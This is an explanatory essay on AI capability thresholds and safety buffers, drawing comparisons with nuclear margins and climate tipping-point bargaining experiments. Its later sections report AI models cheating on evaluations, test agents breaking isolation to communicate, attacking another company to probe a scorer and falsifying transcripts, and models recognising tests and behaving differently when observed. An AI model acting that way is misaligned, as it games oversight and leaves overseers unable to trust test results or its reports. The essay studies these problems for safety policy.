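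In the July 2026 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, Anthropic revised for the second time in four months its test for a twofold acceleration of AI progress, and conceded that this threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". In November, the company said it had activated part of the policy, according to a Financial Times report relayed by Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026).

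Later that month Anthropic postponed the start of training for its next model from November to January. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company wanted the time to strengthen its security and alignment work. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that no incident had prompted the delay. So a company with looser commitments may still slow down, but outsiders can't count on it doing so.

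### When a company cannot rule it out

Google calls its thresholds *critical capability levels* and sets an alert below each one. Newman, Raman and colleagues (2025) recount in *How to Say No to the Next AI Release* that Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview model passed the alert for cyberattacks in 2025. Google thought a revised model might reach the critical level within months, and it sped up its preparations. This is how a buffer should work, since Google acted while it still believed it had time. Newman and colleagues, who work on AI policy at the University of California, Berkeley, object that Google alone decided where the threshold was and whether the model had crossed it.

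OpenAI uses two capability levels, High and Critical. A model at High could make existing routes to severe harm easier to follow, so OpenAI requires safeguards before releasing it. A model at Critical could create new routes to severe harm, so OpenAI also requires safeguards during development.

Both Anthropic and OpenAI also apply safeguards when they merely can't rule out that a model has crossed a threshold. Let $p$ be the probability that it has, $H$ the harm that safeguards would then prevent, and $C$ the cost of the safeguards. Applying them is worthwhile if

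$$pH > C.$$

If the harm would be 1,000 times the cost of a precaution, a probability of harm just over 0.1% is enough to justify it. Anthropic's 2024 policy put the burden of proof on the company by requiring it to treat a model as having crossed a threshold unless it could show that the model was far enough below. In May 2025, Anthropic applied level 3 safeguards to Claude Opus 4 without having established that the model needed them.

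OpenAI did something similar with GPT-6 Astra. In February 2026 it had treated an earlier model, GPT-5.3-Codex, as High for cyberattacks as a precaution. On 7 August it announced that it could not rule out that the unreleased Astra had reached Critical, and it paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter controls. On 1 September it concluded that Astra had reached Critical. Two days later it began giving selected customers a version that refuses advanced requests about cyberattacks. It limited Astra's full cyber capabilities to a small group of testers.

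If OpenAI had waited for proof, its staff could have kept using a Critical model under weaker controls for 25 more days, so OpenAI's later finding seems to justify the precaution. But OpenAI announced its doubts about a model that already existed. Companies can add safeguards against theft or misuse to a finished model. If the danger is that people could no longer correct the model at all, the developer would need to have its doubts before training it.

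The rule also depends on having stronger safeguards ready. Anthropic could apply level 3 safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it had spent more than a year preparing them. For models that could greatly accelerate AI research, the company now says it cannot guarantee safety alone. A company has to stop if it can't rule out that a model has crossed a threshold and has no adequate safeguards for that threshold, and Anthropic no longer promises to do so in every case.

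### Checking the buffers the nuclear way

A fuel plant's limit on *k* allows for bias, uncertainty and conditions outside the validated range. Each has some counterpart in AI, but these counterparts are mostly unquantified.

The nearest thing to bias in AI testing is failing to get a model's best performance out of it, which can make a dangerous model look safe. Anthropic found in 2024 that some of its tests had left out basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or choosing the best of several attempts. ARC-AGI-3, a set of game-like puzzles whose rules the player has to work out, gives an idea of how large the effect can be. On the day GPT-6 Astra launched, it scored 62.7% with the standard software that the ARC Prize Foundation uses to compare models. It scored 99.9% with software that used OpenAI's own method of managing the model's memory.

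AI developers can't measure this bias as nuclear analysts do, because they know of no model exactly at a dangerous threshold, so they can't tell how far below the threshold their tests would place such a model. Developers discover some of the bias later, when they retest old models with better methods. A model that deliberately did badly on a test would add a further error, which more skilful testing might not reveal.

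The two fields also handle overcautious tests differently. Nuclear analysts do not reduce the safety margin when a program overestimates *k*. Under Anthropic's 2023 policy, if a test triggered too early and the model was not close to being dangerous, the company would design a new test and continue training. A nuclear plant's operator has to persuade the regulator to accept a smaller margin, whereas Anthropic needed only the approval of its own board, after consulting a trust it had set up to oversee the company.

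The limited range over which capability tests are validated is an even bigger problem. METR estimates a model's *time horizon*, the length of task that the model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. METR fits a curve to the model's success rates on tasks of different lengths and finds where it crosses 50%. Its suite has 228 tasks, but only five take people 16 hours or longer. In 2026 METR estimated that an early version of Claude Mythos Preview had a time horizon of at least 16 hours, and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with these tasks.

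A simplified version of the curve shows why. Let $P$ be the model's success rate on tasks of length $t$, and $h$ its time horizon:

$$P = \frac{1}{1 + t/h}.$$

If a model completes 80% of eight-hour tasks, its time horizon is 32 hours. At 89% it is about 65 hours, and at 94% about 125 hours. A few extra successes, or a few faulty tasks that no model could pass, are therefore enough to change the estimate by a factor of two.

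The five long tasks are also too few to settle the matter. A model that could do exactly half of all such tasks would complete at least four of these five about 19% of the time by chance. The NRC would consider five benchmarks too few, and a single doubling of the time horizon far exceeds the threshold for a large extrapolation in its older guide.

METR could add longer tasks, but it would have to find people to spend several working days on each one to establish how long it takes. It would also have to keep adding longer ones, because if time horizons double every four months, a suite that reached 64 hours instead of 16 would remain useful for only eight more months.

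Even a perfect measurement wouldn't show which time horizon is dangerous. In 2023 Anthropic pointed out a related weakness in its AI safety levels, a problem it compared to building an aeroplane while flying it. The higher levels cover systems that nobody has built, whereas the highest biosafety levels cover germs that already exist.

### How many months a buffer lasts

The uranium in a tank doesn't increase unless someone adds more. AI developers intend to keep increasing capability, so the time a buffer lasts matters at least as much as its size. If a buffer is a factor of $B$ and capability doubles every $d$ months, the buffer lasts

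$$T = d \log_2 B.$$

METR's time horizons doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025, but more recent estimates put the doubling time at about four months.

| Buffer in task length | Doubling every 7 months | Doubling every 4 months |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 7 months | 4 months |
| 4 times | 14 months | 8 months |
| 8 times | 21 months | 12 months |

A company that needs a year to prepare its next safeguards would therefore need a buffer of about 3.3 times at the slower pace and 8 times at the faster one. A fixed buffer becomes less useful as progress speeds up, which is when developers are likely to need it most. By the same arithmetic, Anthropic's delay of about six weeks corresponds to a factor of about 1.27 in task length.

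The formula assumes smooth growth, but companies release models one at a time, and each can be a large step. The buffer has to cover the largest likely step as well as the growth during preparation. Let $s$ be that step and $T$ the preparation time. Then

$$B \geq s \times 2^{T/d}.$$

If a new model can double the time horizon at once and preparation takes a year, the company needs a buffer of about 6.6 times at the slower pace and 16 times at the faster one.

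Steps can be much larger than a doubling. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026, the best score by a leading model was 0.5%. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2% in July, and GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on 3 September, which is the figure mentioned above that is comparable with the earlier scores. If a company had set an alert at 25% and a threshold at 50%, no model would have come near the alert in March. Claude Opus 5 would have passed it in July, and Astra would have passed the threshold 41 days later.

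The two models also came from different companies, so to get even those 41 days of warning, OpenAI would have had to treat its competitor's result as an alert about its own next model. ARC-AGI-3 does not measure danger, and a score can jump while the underlying ability grows smoothly, as happens when only perfect answers count. But developers set their alerts on test scores, so they would have to deal with such a jump whatever its cause. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists as a limitation of its risk assessment that relevant capabilities might change suddenly with scale.

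A company can make a buffer last longer by placing the alert lower, which produces more false alarms, or by taking smaller steps. Anthropic's 2024 policy allowed for smaller steps. When a model was just below a threshold, the official responsible for the policy could limit further training to less than the usual fourfold increase until stronger safeguards were in place. This works only if the tests can show that the model is close to the threshold.

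### Borrowing limits from other industries

A capability threshold also does not specify how much danger is acceptable. Other industries often set a *risk threshold*, a limit on the probability of a given harm. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) gives examples. In American aviation, failures that would prevent an aircraft from flying and landing safely should happen no more than once in a billion flight hours. In the British nuclear industry, an annual risk of killing a member of the public is unacceptable above one in 10,000 and broadly acceptable below one in a million.

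Engineers can't check the aviation figure by flying, since a single aircraft would need about 114,000 years to complete a billion hours. They calculate it from the measured failure rates of parts. AI developers have no equivalent failure rates to work from, and Koessler and colleagues therefore think risk estimates for AI are too unreliable to base decisions on. They recommend that companies set risk thresholds, use them to help choose capability thresholds, and then rely mainly on the capability thresholds. They would use the amount of computing power used in training only as a first filter for models that deserve closer attention.

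This would make a company explain why it set its threshold where it did, but a made-up example shows how uncertain the answer can be. Suppose ten groups a year try to black out a city, each with a 0.1% chance of success, so the risk of a blackout is about 1% a year. If society accepts at most another 0.5 percentage points of risk, an AI model may raise each group's chance to no more than 0.15%. The capability threshold is then the level at which a model makes attackers one and a half times as likely to succeed.

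The same limit allows a sixfold increase in each group's chance of success if there is only one group, but an increase of only 5% if there are 100. The capability threshold therefore depends heavily on the number of attackers, which is uncertain and has nothing to do with the AI model. Koessler and colleagues also worry that risk thresholds would give companies an incentive to produce artificially low risk estimates. In this example, at least, people who disagreed about the threshold could see which assumption they disagreed about.

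Other proposals focus on who sets the limits. *Establishing AI risk thresholds*, Özcan's study for the Centre for Future Generations, compares AI with nuclear energy, aviation, food and pharmaceuticals. In those industries, government agencies commonly define the acceptable level of risk, developers must show that their products meet it, and inspectors check repeatedly. AI companies mostly govern themselves, and both the conditions they watch for and the measures they may take in response are loosely defined.

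Newman and colleagues want governments, academics and civil society to help set thresholds for intolerable risks, beyond which a company should be ready to withhold a model. Their proposals cover eight kinds of risk, from weapons and cyberattacks to discrimination and economic disruption. They also recommend margins of safety large enough to allow for uncertainty. Independent bodies could choose those margins with less of a conflict of interest than the companies, but they would have the same trouble working out how large to make them. For example, an outside regulator wouldn't have known the bias in the ARC-AGI-3 scores either.

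Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), of the AI Now Institute, make a harsher criticism in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*. They accuse AI companies and AI safety organisations of "safety revisionism", which means borrowing established terms such as "safety case" and "red-teaming" but weakening their meaning. Their main concern is military uses of AI. They argue that the industry uses an alleged arms race with China, and speculative threats to human existence, to justify lower standards for AI than for other equipment on which lives depend.

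They contrast this with the views of Chauncey Starr, an engineer who worked on the American atomic bomb and later helped found nuclear risk analysis. Starr suggested the risk from nuclear power should never exceed the everyday risks people already accept, which he put at about one death per 10,000 people a year. He also thought that in a democracy, technologists should estimate the risks and let others decide which are acceptable. Koessler and colleagues largely agree with him on this point, since they call regulators the most legitimate bodies to set risk thresholds.

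The comparison with nuclear plants supports part of the accusation. An AI company can publish a threshold and a buffer without measuring any bias, and a reader who knows what a safety margin means in the nuclear industry could easily think the buffer is more reliable than it is. Established safety standards would help most where a model has a specific job, such as identifying military targets. Engineers could then define what counts as a failure, estimate how often it happens, and reject the system if it fails too often.

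It is less clear how those standards would apply to a general-purpose model that someone might steal or that might escape control, because the danger doesn't come from the model failing at a specified job. Anthropic and OpenAI both applied extra safeguards because of catastrophic risks before they were sure that their models needed them, so companies don't always use such risks as an excuse for doing less.

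But version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy comes close to the reasoning that Khlaaf and Myers West describe. Anthropic no longer promises to stop when its safeguards fall short, because a less careful competitor might carry on. It does say that outside bodies governing all the leading developers would probably be the best way to enforce its stricter recommendations.

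## Bargaining experiments with an uncertain catastrophe threshold

Anthropic no longer promises to stop alone, because its competitors might carry on. Governments face a similar problem with climate change, since a country that cuts its emissions pays the full cost and shares the benefit with everyone. Economists have tested whether fear of a shared catastrophe makes people cooperate anyway. It often does if they know the threshold that triggers the catastrophe, but much less reliably if they don't.

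### Ten players and 150 poker chips

Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, recruited 400 students at the University of Magdeburg to play a game in groups of ten. Each player started with €31 and could buy up to twenty poker chips for a common pool, ten at €0.10 each and ten at €1 each. Every chip in the pool paid €0.05 to each member of the group, but if the pool fell short of a threshold, every member lost €15. The chips represented cuts in emissions and the €15 loss represented the catastrophe, though the players heard nothing about climate change.

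Before buying, each player proposed a target for the group and pledged a number of chips. Everyone saw the proposals and pledges, but nobody had to keep to them. The players then bought their chips simultaneously, which ended the game.

When the threshold was 150 chips, eight of the ten groups reached it. The other two failed because a single player in each bought far fewer chips than promised. A fair share of 15 chips cost €6 and left each player with €32.50, compared with €16 if nobody bought anything. When the size of the loss was uncertain, anywhere from €10 to €20, all ten groups reached 150 chips.

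Uncertainty about the threshold had a very different effect. Barrett and Dannenberg told some groups that the threshold was equally likely to be anywhere from 100 to 200, and that a computerised wheel would pick it after they had bought their chips. These groups bought an average of 77 chips. Only one of the ten bought more than 100, which gave it a 7% chance of escaping the loss. When both the threshold and the loss were uncertain, three groups out of ten bought more than 100, and their chances of escape ranged from 9% to 20%. All four groups that bought more than 100 fell short of the threshold the wheel picked.

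Players who didn't know the threshold promised more than those who did. On average, they proposed that their group buy 166 chips and pledged a total of about 158, roughly twice what they bought. About a third of these players bought nothing, and slightly more bought exactly ten chips, the number available at the lower price.

### When one chip matters

Suppose the threshold is 150 and you expect the other nine players to buy 15 chips each. If you buy none, you save €6 but give up €0.75 from the pool and lose €15. You are better off buying your share, so the threat of the loss acts as a penalty. Barrett writes in *Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes* that "nature herself enforces an agreement". But buying nothing is also sensible if you expect nobody else to buy. Economists call this a *coordination game*. The players still have to agree on what to do, and talking beforehand helps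 them.

If the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200, each chip beyond the first 100 lowers the chance of the loss by only one percentage point. That is worth €0.15 to a player who stands to lose €15. With the €0.05 from the pool, an expensive chip returns €0.20 to the player who bought it for €1, but €2 to the group as a whole. The group would do best to buy all 200 chips, but each player would do best to let the others pay, which makes the game a *prisoners' dilemma*.

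The width of the uncertain range determines which game people are playing. If the range is $w$ chips wide, each chip within it is worth $15/w$ to its buyer in reduced risk. An expensive chip costs €0.95 after the return from the pool, so it is worth buying if

$$\frac{15}{w} \geq 0.95, \qquad \text{or} \qquad w \leq 15.8.$$

The theory therefore predicts that groups can cooperate if the range is ten chips wide but not if it is twenty. *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2014) tested this with 500 students.

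| Threshold | Reduced risk from one chip, to its buyer | Groups sure to avoid the loss | Players who kept their pledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | decisive | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145–155 | €1.50 | 4 of 10 | 80% |
| 140–160 | €0.75 | none | 55% |
| 135–165 | €0.50 | none | 46% |
| 100–200 | €0.15 | none | 18% |

The six groups that fell short in the 145–155 version still had at least a 30% chance of avoiding the loss, so the change across the predicted line was large. The success rates for the known threshold and the widest range match those from 2012 and may come from the same groups.

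Barrett and Dannenberg conclude that better early warning signals could help countries cooperate, but only if the signals made the uncertainty about the threshold very small. Barrett doubts this is possible for the climate, according to Climate Central. The forecasts for the Atlantic circulation suggest he is right, because their intervals span many decades.

### More rounds and dearer safety

These students played only once, whereas countries negotiate repeatedly and can see what others have done. Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025) therefore ran a ten-round game in *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*. Groups of six players started with $40 each and lost 90% of their remaining money if the group's contributions fell short of a threshold. When the threshold was known to be $120, 90% of groups reached it. When it could be anywhere from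 $0 to $240, only 30% of groups contributed at least $120. But the average group contribution fell only from $119 to $101, a far smaller drop than in the single-round game.

Halfway through, some of the groups with an uncertain threshold received a surprise warning that narrowed the range. Narrowing it to between $84 and $156 made little difference. When it was narrowed to between $108 and $132, contributions rose and 70% of groups reached $120. That is well above 30%, but with ten groups in each condition the difference could be chance. Only 20% of the groups given the narrower range reached $132, which would have made them completely safe for $22 a player.

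The same researchers later recruited 750 people online for a similar game, described in Hurlstone, White and Newell's *Sensitivity of collective action to early-warning signals of shifting climate tipping points*. Uncertainty about the threshold did not significantly reduce contributions when reaching the expected threshold took half of the players' money. When it took three quarters, 64% of groups succeeded with a known threshold, and 28% contributed as much when it was uncertain. So even knowing the threshold exactly may not be enough if safety is expensive. Some groups learned halfway through that the threshold was higher than they had thought. They contributed more after the warning, but were not significantly more likely to reach the new level than groups that had faced a high, uncertain threshold from the start.

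These experiments broadly support the original finding, but the size of the effect depends heavily on the rules. Hurlstone and colleagues warn that nobody knows how to match the game's numbers to real climate negotiations. For instance, the players knew the exact odds, which governments don't. *Collective action within an environment of unknown unknowns* reports that studies disagree about whether unknown odds make cooperation worse. However, earlier research found that people cooperate more with an uncertain threshold than with none.

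Barrett and Dannenberg recommend changing the incentives instead of relying on fear. The Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer, restricts trade with countries that don't join. A country that stays out therefore loses some trade whether or not anyone knows how much damage the ozone layer can take.

### Stopping at the safe end

A group that can't locate a threshold can still agree to stay below the lowest level where it might be. Johan Rockström and colleagues used this rule in 2009 when they proposed *planetary boundaries*, limits on how far people should change the Earth's natural systems. Evidence from past climates suggested that the large polar ice sheets had tipped when carbon dioxide was between 350 and 550 parts per million, so the researchers set the boundary at 350.

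In the poker chip game, the equivalent is to buy 200 chips. This is the best choice for the group only because the loss is large. With the threshold somewhere from 100 to 200, an expensive chip returns €0.50 to the group from the pool. If each player stands to lose $X$ euros, the chip also reduces the group's expected loss by $X/10$. The group gains from buying it if

$$0.5 + \frac{X}{10} \geq 1,$$

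which means a loss of at least €5 each. If the loss were smaller, going all the way to the safe end would cost the group more than it saved.

The rule is also hard to follow. The atmosphere already contains more than 350 parts per million of carbon dioxide. Barrett and Dannenberg's model suggests that countries could agree that 350 is the best target, propose a weaker one, pledge too little to meet it, and then do less than they pledged. They could pass 550 even though they all wanted to avoid it.

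*‘Tipping points’ confuse and can distract from urgent climate action (2024)* objects more broadly to using tipping points as goals. It argues that they are too uncertain and abstract to prompt action, and that people confuse policy targets, such as 2°C of warming, with properties of the climate. The rule is also hard to apply to AI because it needs a credible lower end to the range. Rockström and colleagues could look for one in the history of the ice sheets, but AI has no comparable record.

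### What survival tells you

If you have already entered the uncertain range and nothing has happened, whether you should feel safer depends on what you believed beforehand.

Suppose a threshold is equally likely to be anywhere from 10 to 20, and crossing it causes an immediate disaster. At 10, the next step of one unit has a 10% chance of crossing it. If you reach 15 safely, the threshold must lie in the remaining five units, so the next step carries a 20% risk. In general, if the range ends at $b$ and you are at $x$, a step of size $s$ within the range carries a risk of

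$$\frac{s}{b-x}.$$

*Watch Your Step* (Lemoine and Traeger, 2014) includes this kind of learning in a model of the climate and the economy, where the policymaker finds the threshold only by crossing it. An earlier working paper, *Tipping Points and Ambiguity in the Economics of Climate Change* (Lemoine and Traeger, 2012), treats the threshold as equally likely to be anywhere between the highest temperature reached so far and 4.27°C of warming since 1900. By the formula above, another 0.1°C of warming carries a risk of crossing the threshold of about 6% at 2.5°C and 13% at 3.5°C. In Lemoine and Traeger's simulations, the strongest tipping points raised the best carbon tax for 2015 from about $10 to about $14 per tonne of carbon dioxide and lowered the best peak temperature by up to 0.5°C.

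Now suppose you don't even know roughly how large the threshold is. You think it lies between 10 and 1,000, spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, so it is as likely to be between 10 and 20 as between 100 and 200. The risk of the first step is

$$\frac{\ln(11/10)}{\ln(1000/10)} \approx 2.1\%.$$

After you reach 15 safely, the risk of the next step is

$$\frac{\ln(16/15)}{\ln(1000/15)} \approx 1.5\%.$$

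Survival is now reassuring, because you have ruled out very little of the range and each unit is a smaller proportional change than the last. The risk per unit keeps falling until about 370, then rises as you approach 1,000.

| Belief at the start | Risk of going from 10 to 11 | Risk of going from 15 to 16 |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold equally likely anywhere from 10 to 20 | 10% | 20% |
| Threshold spread logarithmically from 10 to 1,000 | 2.1% | 1.5% |
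| 50% chance of no threshold, otherwise as in the top row | 5% | 6.7% |

In the bottom row, reaching 15 safely makes the next step more dangerous, even though the probability that there is no threshold rises from 50% to 67%.

Step size also matters. Under the logarithmic belief, doubling from 10 to 20 carries a 15% risk, the next doubling carries 18%, and doubling from 80 to 160 carries 27%. AI developers often measure progress in doublings, so a long run of safe releases need not make the next one safer, even under a belief that makes small steps look reassuring. Iterative deployment can still show how systems fail, but one safe release doesn't by itself show that the next will be safe.

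### Disasters that take time to appear

In the work described so far, disaster strikes as soon as the threshold is crossed, but an ice sheet might pass its threshold decades before anyone notices. Liski and Salanié (2026), in *Catastrophes, delays, and learning*, compare this delay to a skater on thin ice. The first crack starts the catastrophe, but the ice breaks later, and in their model people can see only the break.

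They call the probability that past steps have already triggered a catastrophe the *legacy* of the past. Suppose you jump from 10 to 15 when the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere from 10 to 20. There is a 50% chance that you have crossed it. If a triggered disaster has a 10% chance of arriving each year, then after five quiet years the probability that one is on its way is

$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.9^5}{0.5 \times 0.9^5 + 0.5} \approx 37\%.$$

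After twenty quiet years it is about 11%. Waiting provides information, as long as you don't take further steps that add new risks. How quickly you got where you are also matters, because you have had less time to see the effects of recent steps.

Liski and Salanié contrast this with two common approaches. In the usual models of an unknown threshold, one safe moment proves that you haven't crossed it. Hazard-rate models, which Li, Crépin and Lindahl review in *The Economics of Tipping Points*, typically give each state of the system its own chance of disaster. Liski and Salanié point out that people in such models learn nothing from surviving.

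The best response to a high legacy depends on whether caution can still reduce the damage. If it can't do much, a planner should take more risks, because there is less reason to give up benefits before the disaster arrives. If caution would help, the planner should cut back sharply and can resume after enough time has passed without a disaster. In a pandemic, this could mean an early lockdown, after which infections rise again. Resuming after a pause is not necessarily an admission that the pause was a mistake.

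### Calls to slow AI down

In September 2026, Anthropic's Dario Amodei published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. According to the news agency ANI, he proposed putting independent evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperating internationally. Coordination could include a speed limit like the one Chan and colleagues suggested. Anthropic committed to the evaluators without waiting for other companies. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed that the industry should pace itself and promised to match that commitment. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta suggested that an industry-wide slowdown wasn't necessary, and pointed out that Meta had delayed one of its models over safety and security concerns.

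Governments responded cautiously. The Associated Press reported that President Trump vowed never to "stifle" AI. On 29 September he and six technology companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls and outside auditors, which no court can enforce. A few days earlier, the United States and China had agreed to set up a channel for discussing AI incidents and to hold further talks.

Two leading companies quickly agreed to admit evaluators, probably the least demanding of Amodei's three proposals. In the poker chip game, many players who didn't know the threshold likewise bought only the cheap chips. The comparison is loose, because a player who bought nothing saved money but didn't gain an advantage over a competitor, as an AI company might by carrying on while others slowed down. But there are only a few leading AI companies, and they can adjust to each other's behaviour, as players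 could in the ten-round games. Evaluators inside each company could check whether it was keeping its promises, but a penalty like the Montreal Protocol's trade restrictions would give it a stronger reason to keep them.

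## AI systems that respond to being tested

Evaluators inside an AI company could check whether it kept its promises, but they would still depend on tests of its models, and a model may behave differently when it is being tested. Climate science and nuclear engineering didn't have to deal with this problem, because ocean currents and neutrons don't change their behavior in response to being observed. In a nuclear plant, only the people adapt, as the workers at Tokaimura did when they abandoned the approved procedure.

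AI adapts in four ways. Training can raise a test score without improving the quality the test is meant to measure. A model can recognise a test and behave differently during it. After testing ends, developers and users can change what the model can do. Finally, society can build defences, which move the unrecoverable threshold further away. These defences are welcome, but they may also make earlier estimates of the threshold out of date.

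### Scores that rise without the quality

Suppose a developer trains many versions of a model and keeps the one with the highest score. Each score is the sum of real quality $Q$ and an error $E$, which comes from luck or from flaws in the test that a model can exploit. If the two are independent and follow bell curves centred on zero, with variances $\sigma_Q^2$ and $\sigma_E^2$, the average real quality of a version that scores $s$ is

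$$\frac{\sigma_Q^2}{\sigma_Q^2 + \sigma_E^2}\, s.$$

When the candidate with the highest test score is selected, and quality and measurement error vary equally, only half of its lead over the average candidate is real, on average. An engineer who tried thousands of tank shapes and kept the one with the lowest calculated *k* would have a mild version of the same problem. Training an AI system makes the problem worse because it rewards whatever raises the score, including new ways of exploiting the test.

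METR (2026) ran into this in June when it tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same software. It exploited faults in the test environment or used methods that the task ruled out. The estimate depended almost entirely on what METR did with those attempts:

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
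|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard it | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | over 270 hours | outside the reliable range |

The highest estimate of Sol's time horizon is about 24 times the lowest. If time horizons double every four months, that gap equals about a year and a half of progress. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, the lowest estimate puts Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6, while the highest is nearly seven working weeks.

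None of the three ways to score an attempt in which a model cheats is clearly right. Counting the attempt as a failure can make the model look too weak, because it might have been able to do the task honestly. Counting it as a success credits the model with work it didn't do. Discarding these attempts left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative.

METR considered none of the figures robust, so it relied on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had supplied. It concluded that Sol was not far beyond other leading models. That is probably correct, but a trend is weak evidence about whether a new model has departed from it, and the same cheating could also have affected the other benchmarks.

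### Agents that attacked a company to understand their score

The following month, some of OpenAI's own test agents went much further and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes what two METR researchers and a colleague from Redwood Research found in six days at OpenAI. OpenAI had set tens of thousands of agents to work on hacking tasks and meant to keep them isolated from each other. About 1,200 found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Some 700 of them then took part in the attack.

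The agents seem to have attacked mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers. They expected it to check whether they had reached their answers in the intended way, so much of their joint effort went into getting past that check. As far as METR knows, OpenAI had never built such a check, so the agents were reacting to a measurement they had only imagined. They also interfered with the evidence, since about 7% of the transcripts METR examined contained small falsifications.

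Many of the agents that first looked for a way to cheat had tasks that were impossible because of mistakes in the test. They could pass only by cheating, so a better test might have led to much less cheating. But OpenAI didn't know in advance that the flawed test would lead to an attack on another company. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the rest. Nobody would have seen this by testing the agents one at a time.

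One of the investigators, writing on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called the incident a major warning shot that might be the last. In June, METR had already given a reason to doubt that such warnings would continue. It found Sol's open misbehaviour somewhat reassuring, because it suggested that OpenAI would also notice something worse. If later models misbehaved much less, METR would worry that they had learned to avoid detection. A clean test result alone would then not show whether a model had improved or had become better at hiding its misbehaviour.

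### Models that recognise a test

*Evaluation awareness* is a model's recognition that it is being tested. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, reported that evaluation awareness had risen from 2% to 20.6% in one experimental OpenAI training run.

A rise in test awareness could distort the results of a safety test. Suppose a model misbehaves 10% of the time when it doesn't recognise a test and never when it does. If the share of tests it recognises rises from 2% to 20.6%, its measured rate of misbehaviour falls from 9.8% to 7.9%. The model seems to have improved by about a fifth, although its behaviour outside the tests hasn't changed.

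Real models don't switch neatly between one behaviour in tests and another outside them. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) distinguishes recognising a test from saying so and from acting on it. Saying so is the easiest of the three for researchers to notice, because many models write out their reasoning before they answer. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) found very few such remarks in its tests, but treats the count as a lower bound because a model may recognise a test without mentioning it.

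There is some evidence that AI models behave differently when they recognise a test. Anthropic altered the internal activity of Claude Sonnet 4.5 to suppress signs of evaluation awareness, and in some cases the model became more likely to misbehave when given a tempting opportunity. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) describes another case, in which an outside evaluator declined to assess the alignment of a leading model because it mentioned being tested too often for the results to be reliable.

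The broadest study of freely available models, *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues, 2026), found more mixed results. It asked 37 models to tell test conversations from ordinary ones. The best model rated a random test conversation as more likely to be a test than a random ordinary one 71% of the time, compared with 50% for chance and 82% for people. Much of this ability came from recognizing the format. When the researchers changed the conversations so that exam-style wording no longer went with an actual test, the best score fell to 62%, and two models that had done well dropped to about chance.

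Nayan and colleagues also gave 35 models harmful requests with different introductions. The models complied with 18% of the plain requests, 13.2% of those that mentioned a grader and 12.2% of those that said the situation was real. The paper concludes that tests overstate how safe a model is in use, but the last two figures don't show this, since the models were slightly more careful when told that the situation was real than when told about a grader. The results do show that a sentence with no bearing on the harm, such as a mention of a grader, can change a safety score by about a quarter.

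### After the testers have finished

A test result describes a model with the tools and instructions it had at the time. Better fine-tuning and prompting can later make the same model more capable, and Anthropic allowed for this when it set its testing schedule. METR thinks that the wording of a task can affect how often a model cheats. A company that changes its standard instructions after a test may therefore change the behaviour that the testers measured.

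Testers can state how much a model can change before their conclusions no longer apply. METR had judged that further small improvements to models like GPT-5 were unlikely to create risks from automated AI research or from models replicating on their own. When OpenAI released GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR checked for important changes in its design, training incentives and access, and concluded that the model was a small improvement of this kind. METR estimated the model's time horizon at 162 minutes, with a range of 75 to 350 minutes.

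This is fairly close to what a nuclear analyst does with a validated range, although METR has to judge which changes matter. In July, the number of agents and the connections between them mattered a great deal. Agents working together reached milestones that METR thinks none could have reached alone, so even a perfect test of one agent would have missed this.

### Tipping points that evolve

Living systems are a better comparison here than oceans or uranium, because they adapt to the pressures on them. Dakos, Matthews and colleagues (2019) argue in *Ecosystem tipping points in an evolving world* that evolution can delay, hasten or hide an ecosystem's tipping point.

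Evolution can delay a tipping point. If some water plants tolerate shade better than others, they leave more offspring as a lake grows murky, and the population can survive in murkier water than before. Evolution can also bring a tipping point closer, because traits that help individuals can weaken the population. Heavy fishing favours cod that breed young and small, because few live long enough to breed later. Smaller fish produce fewer eggs, so the population may collapse under less fishing than it once withstood. Evolution can also hide a tipping point if a population keeps up its numbers by adapting. Anyone counting the animals sees no decline, even as the population uses up the variation it needs to adapt further.

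The Stockholm Resilience Centre (2019) notes that researchers often know little about this variation. It suggests measuring traits such as light sensitivity in water plants, which could improve models of how lakes turn murky. For AI, the equivalent might be monitoring the defenders' spare capacity as well as the number of incidents.

Blake, Barber and colleagues demonstrated two of these effects in a laboratory in *Evolutionary shift of a tipping point can precipitate, or forestall, collapse* (2024). They kept the bacterium *E. coli* and baker's yeast together for 4,000 generations, or about 400 days. They froze samples of the original community so they could later revive it and test old and new communities under the same stresses. As Monash Lens' *How do ecosystems collapse* (2024) explains, communities that had evolved in comfortable conditions collapsed under less stress than their ancestors,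 while those that had evolved under stress could withstand more. The added fragility had no effect until the researchers made conditions worse, so ordinary monitoring would not have revealed it.

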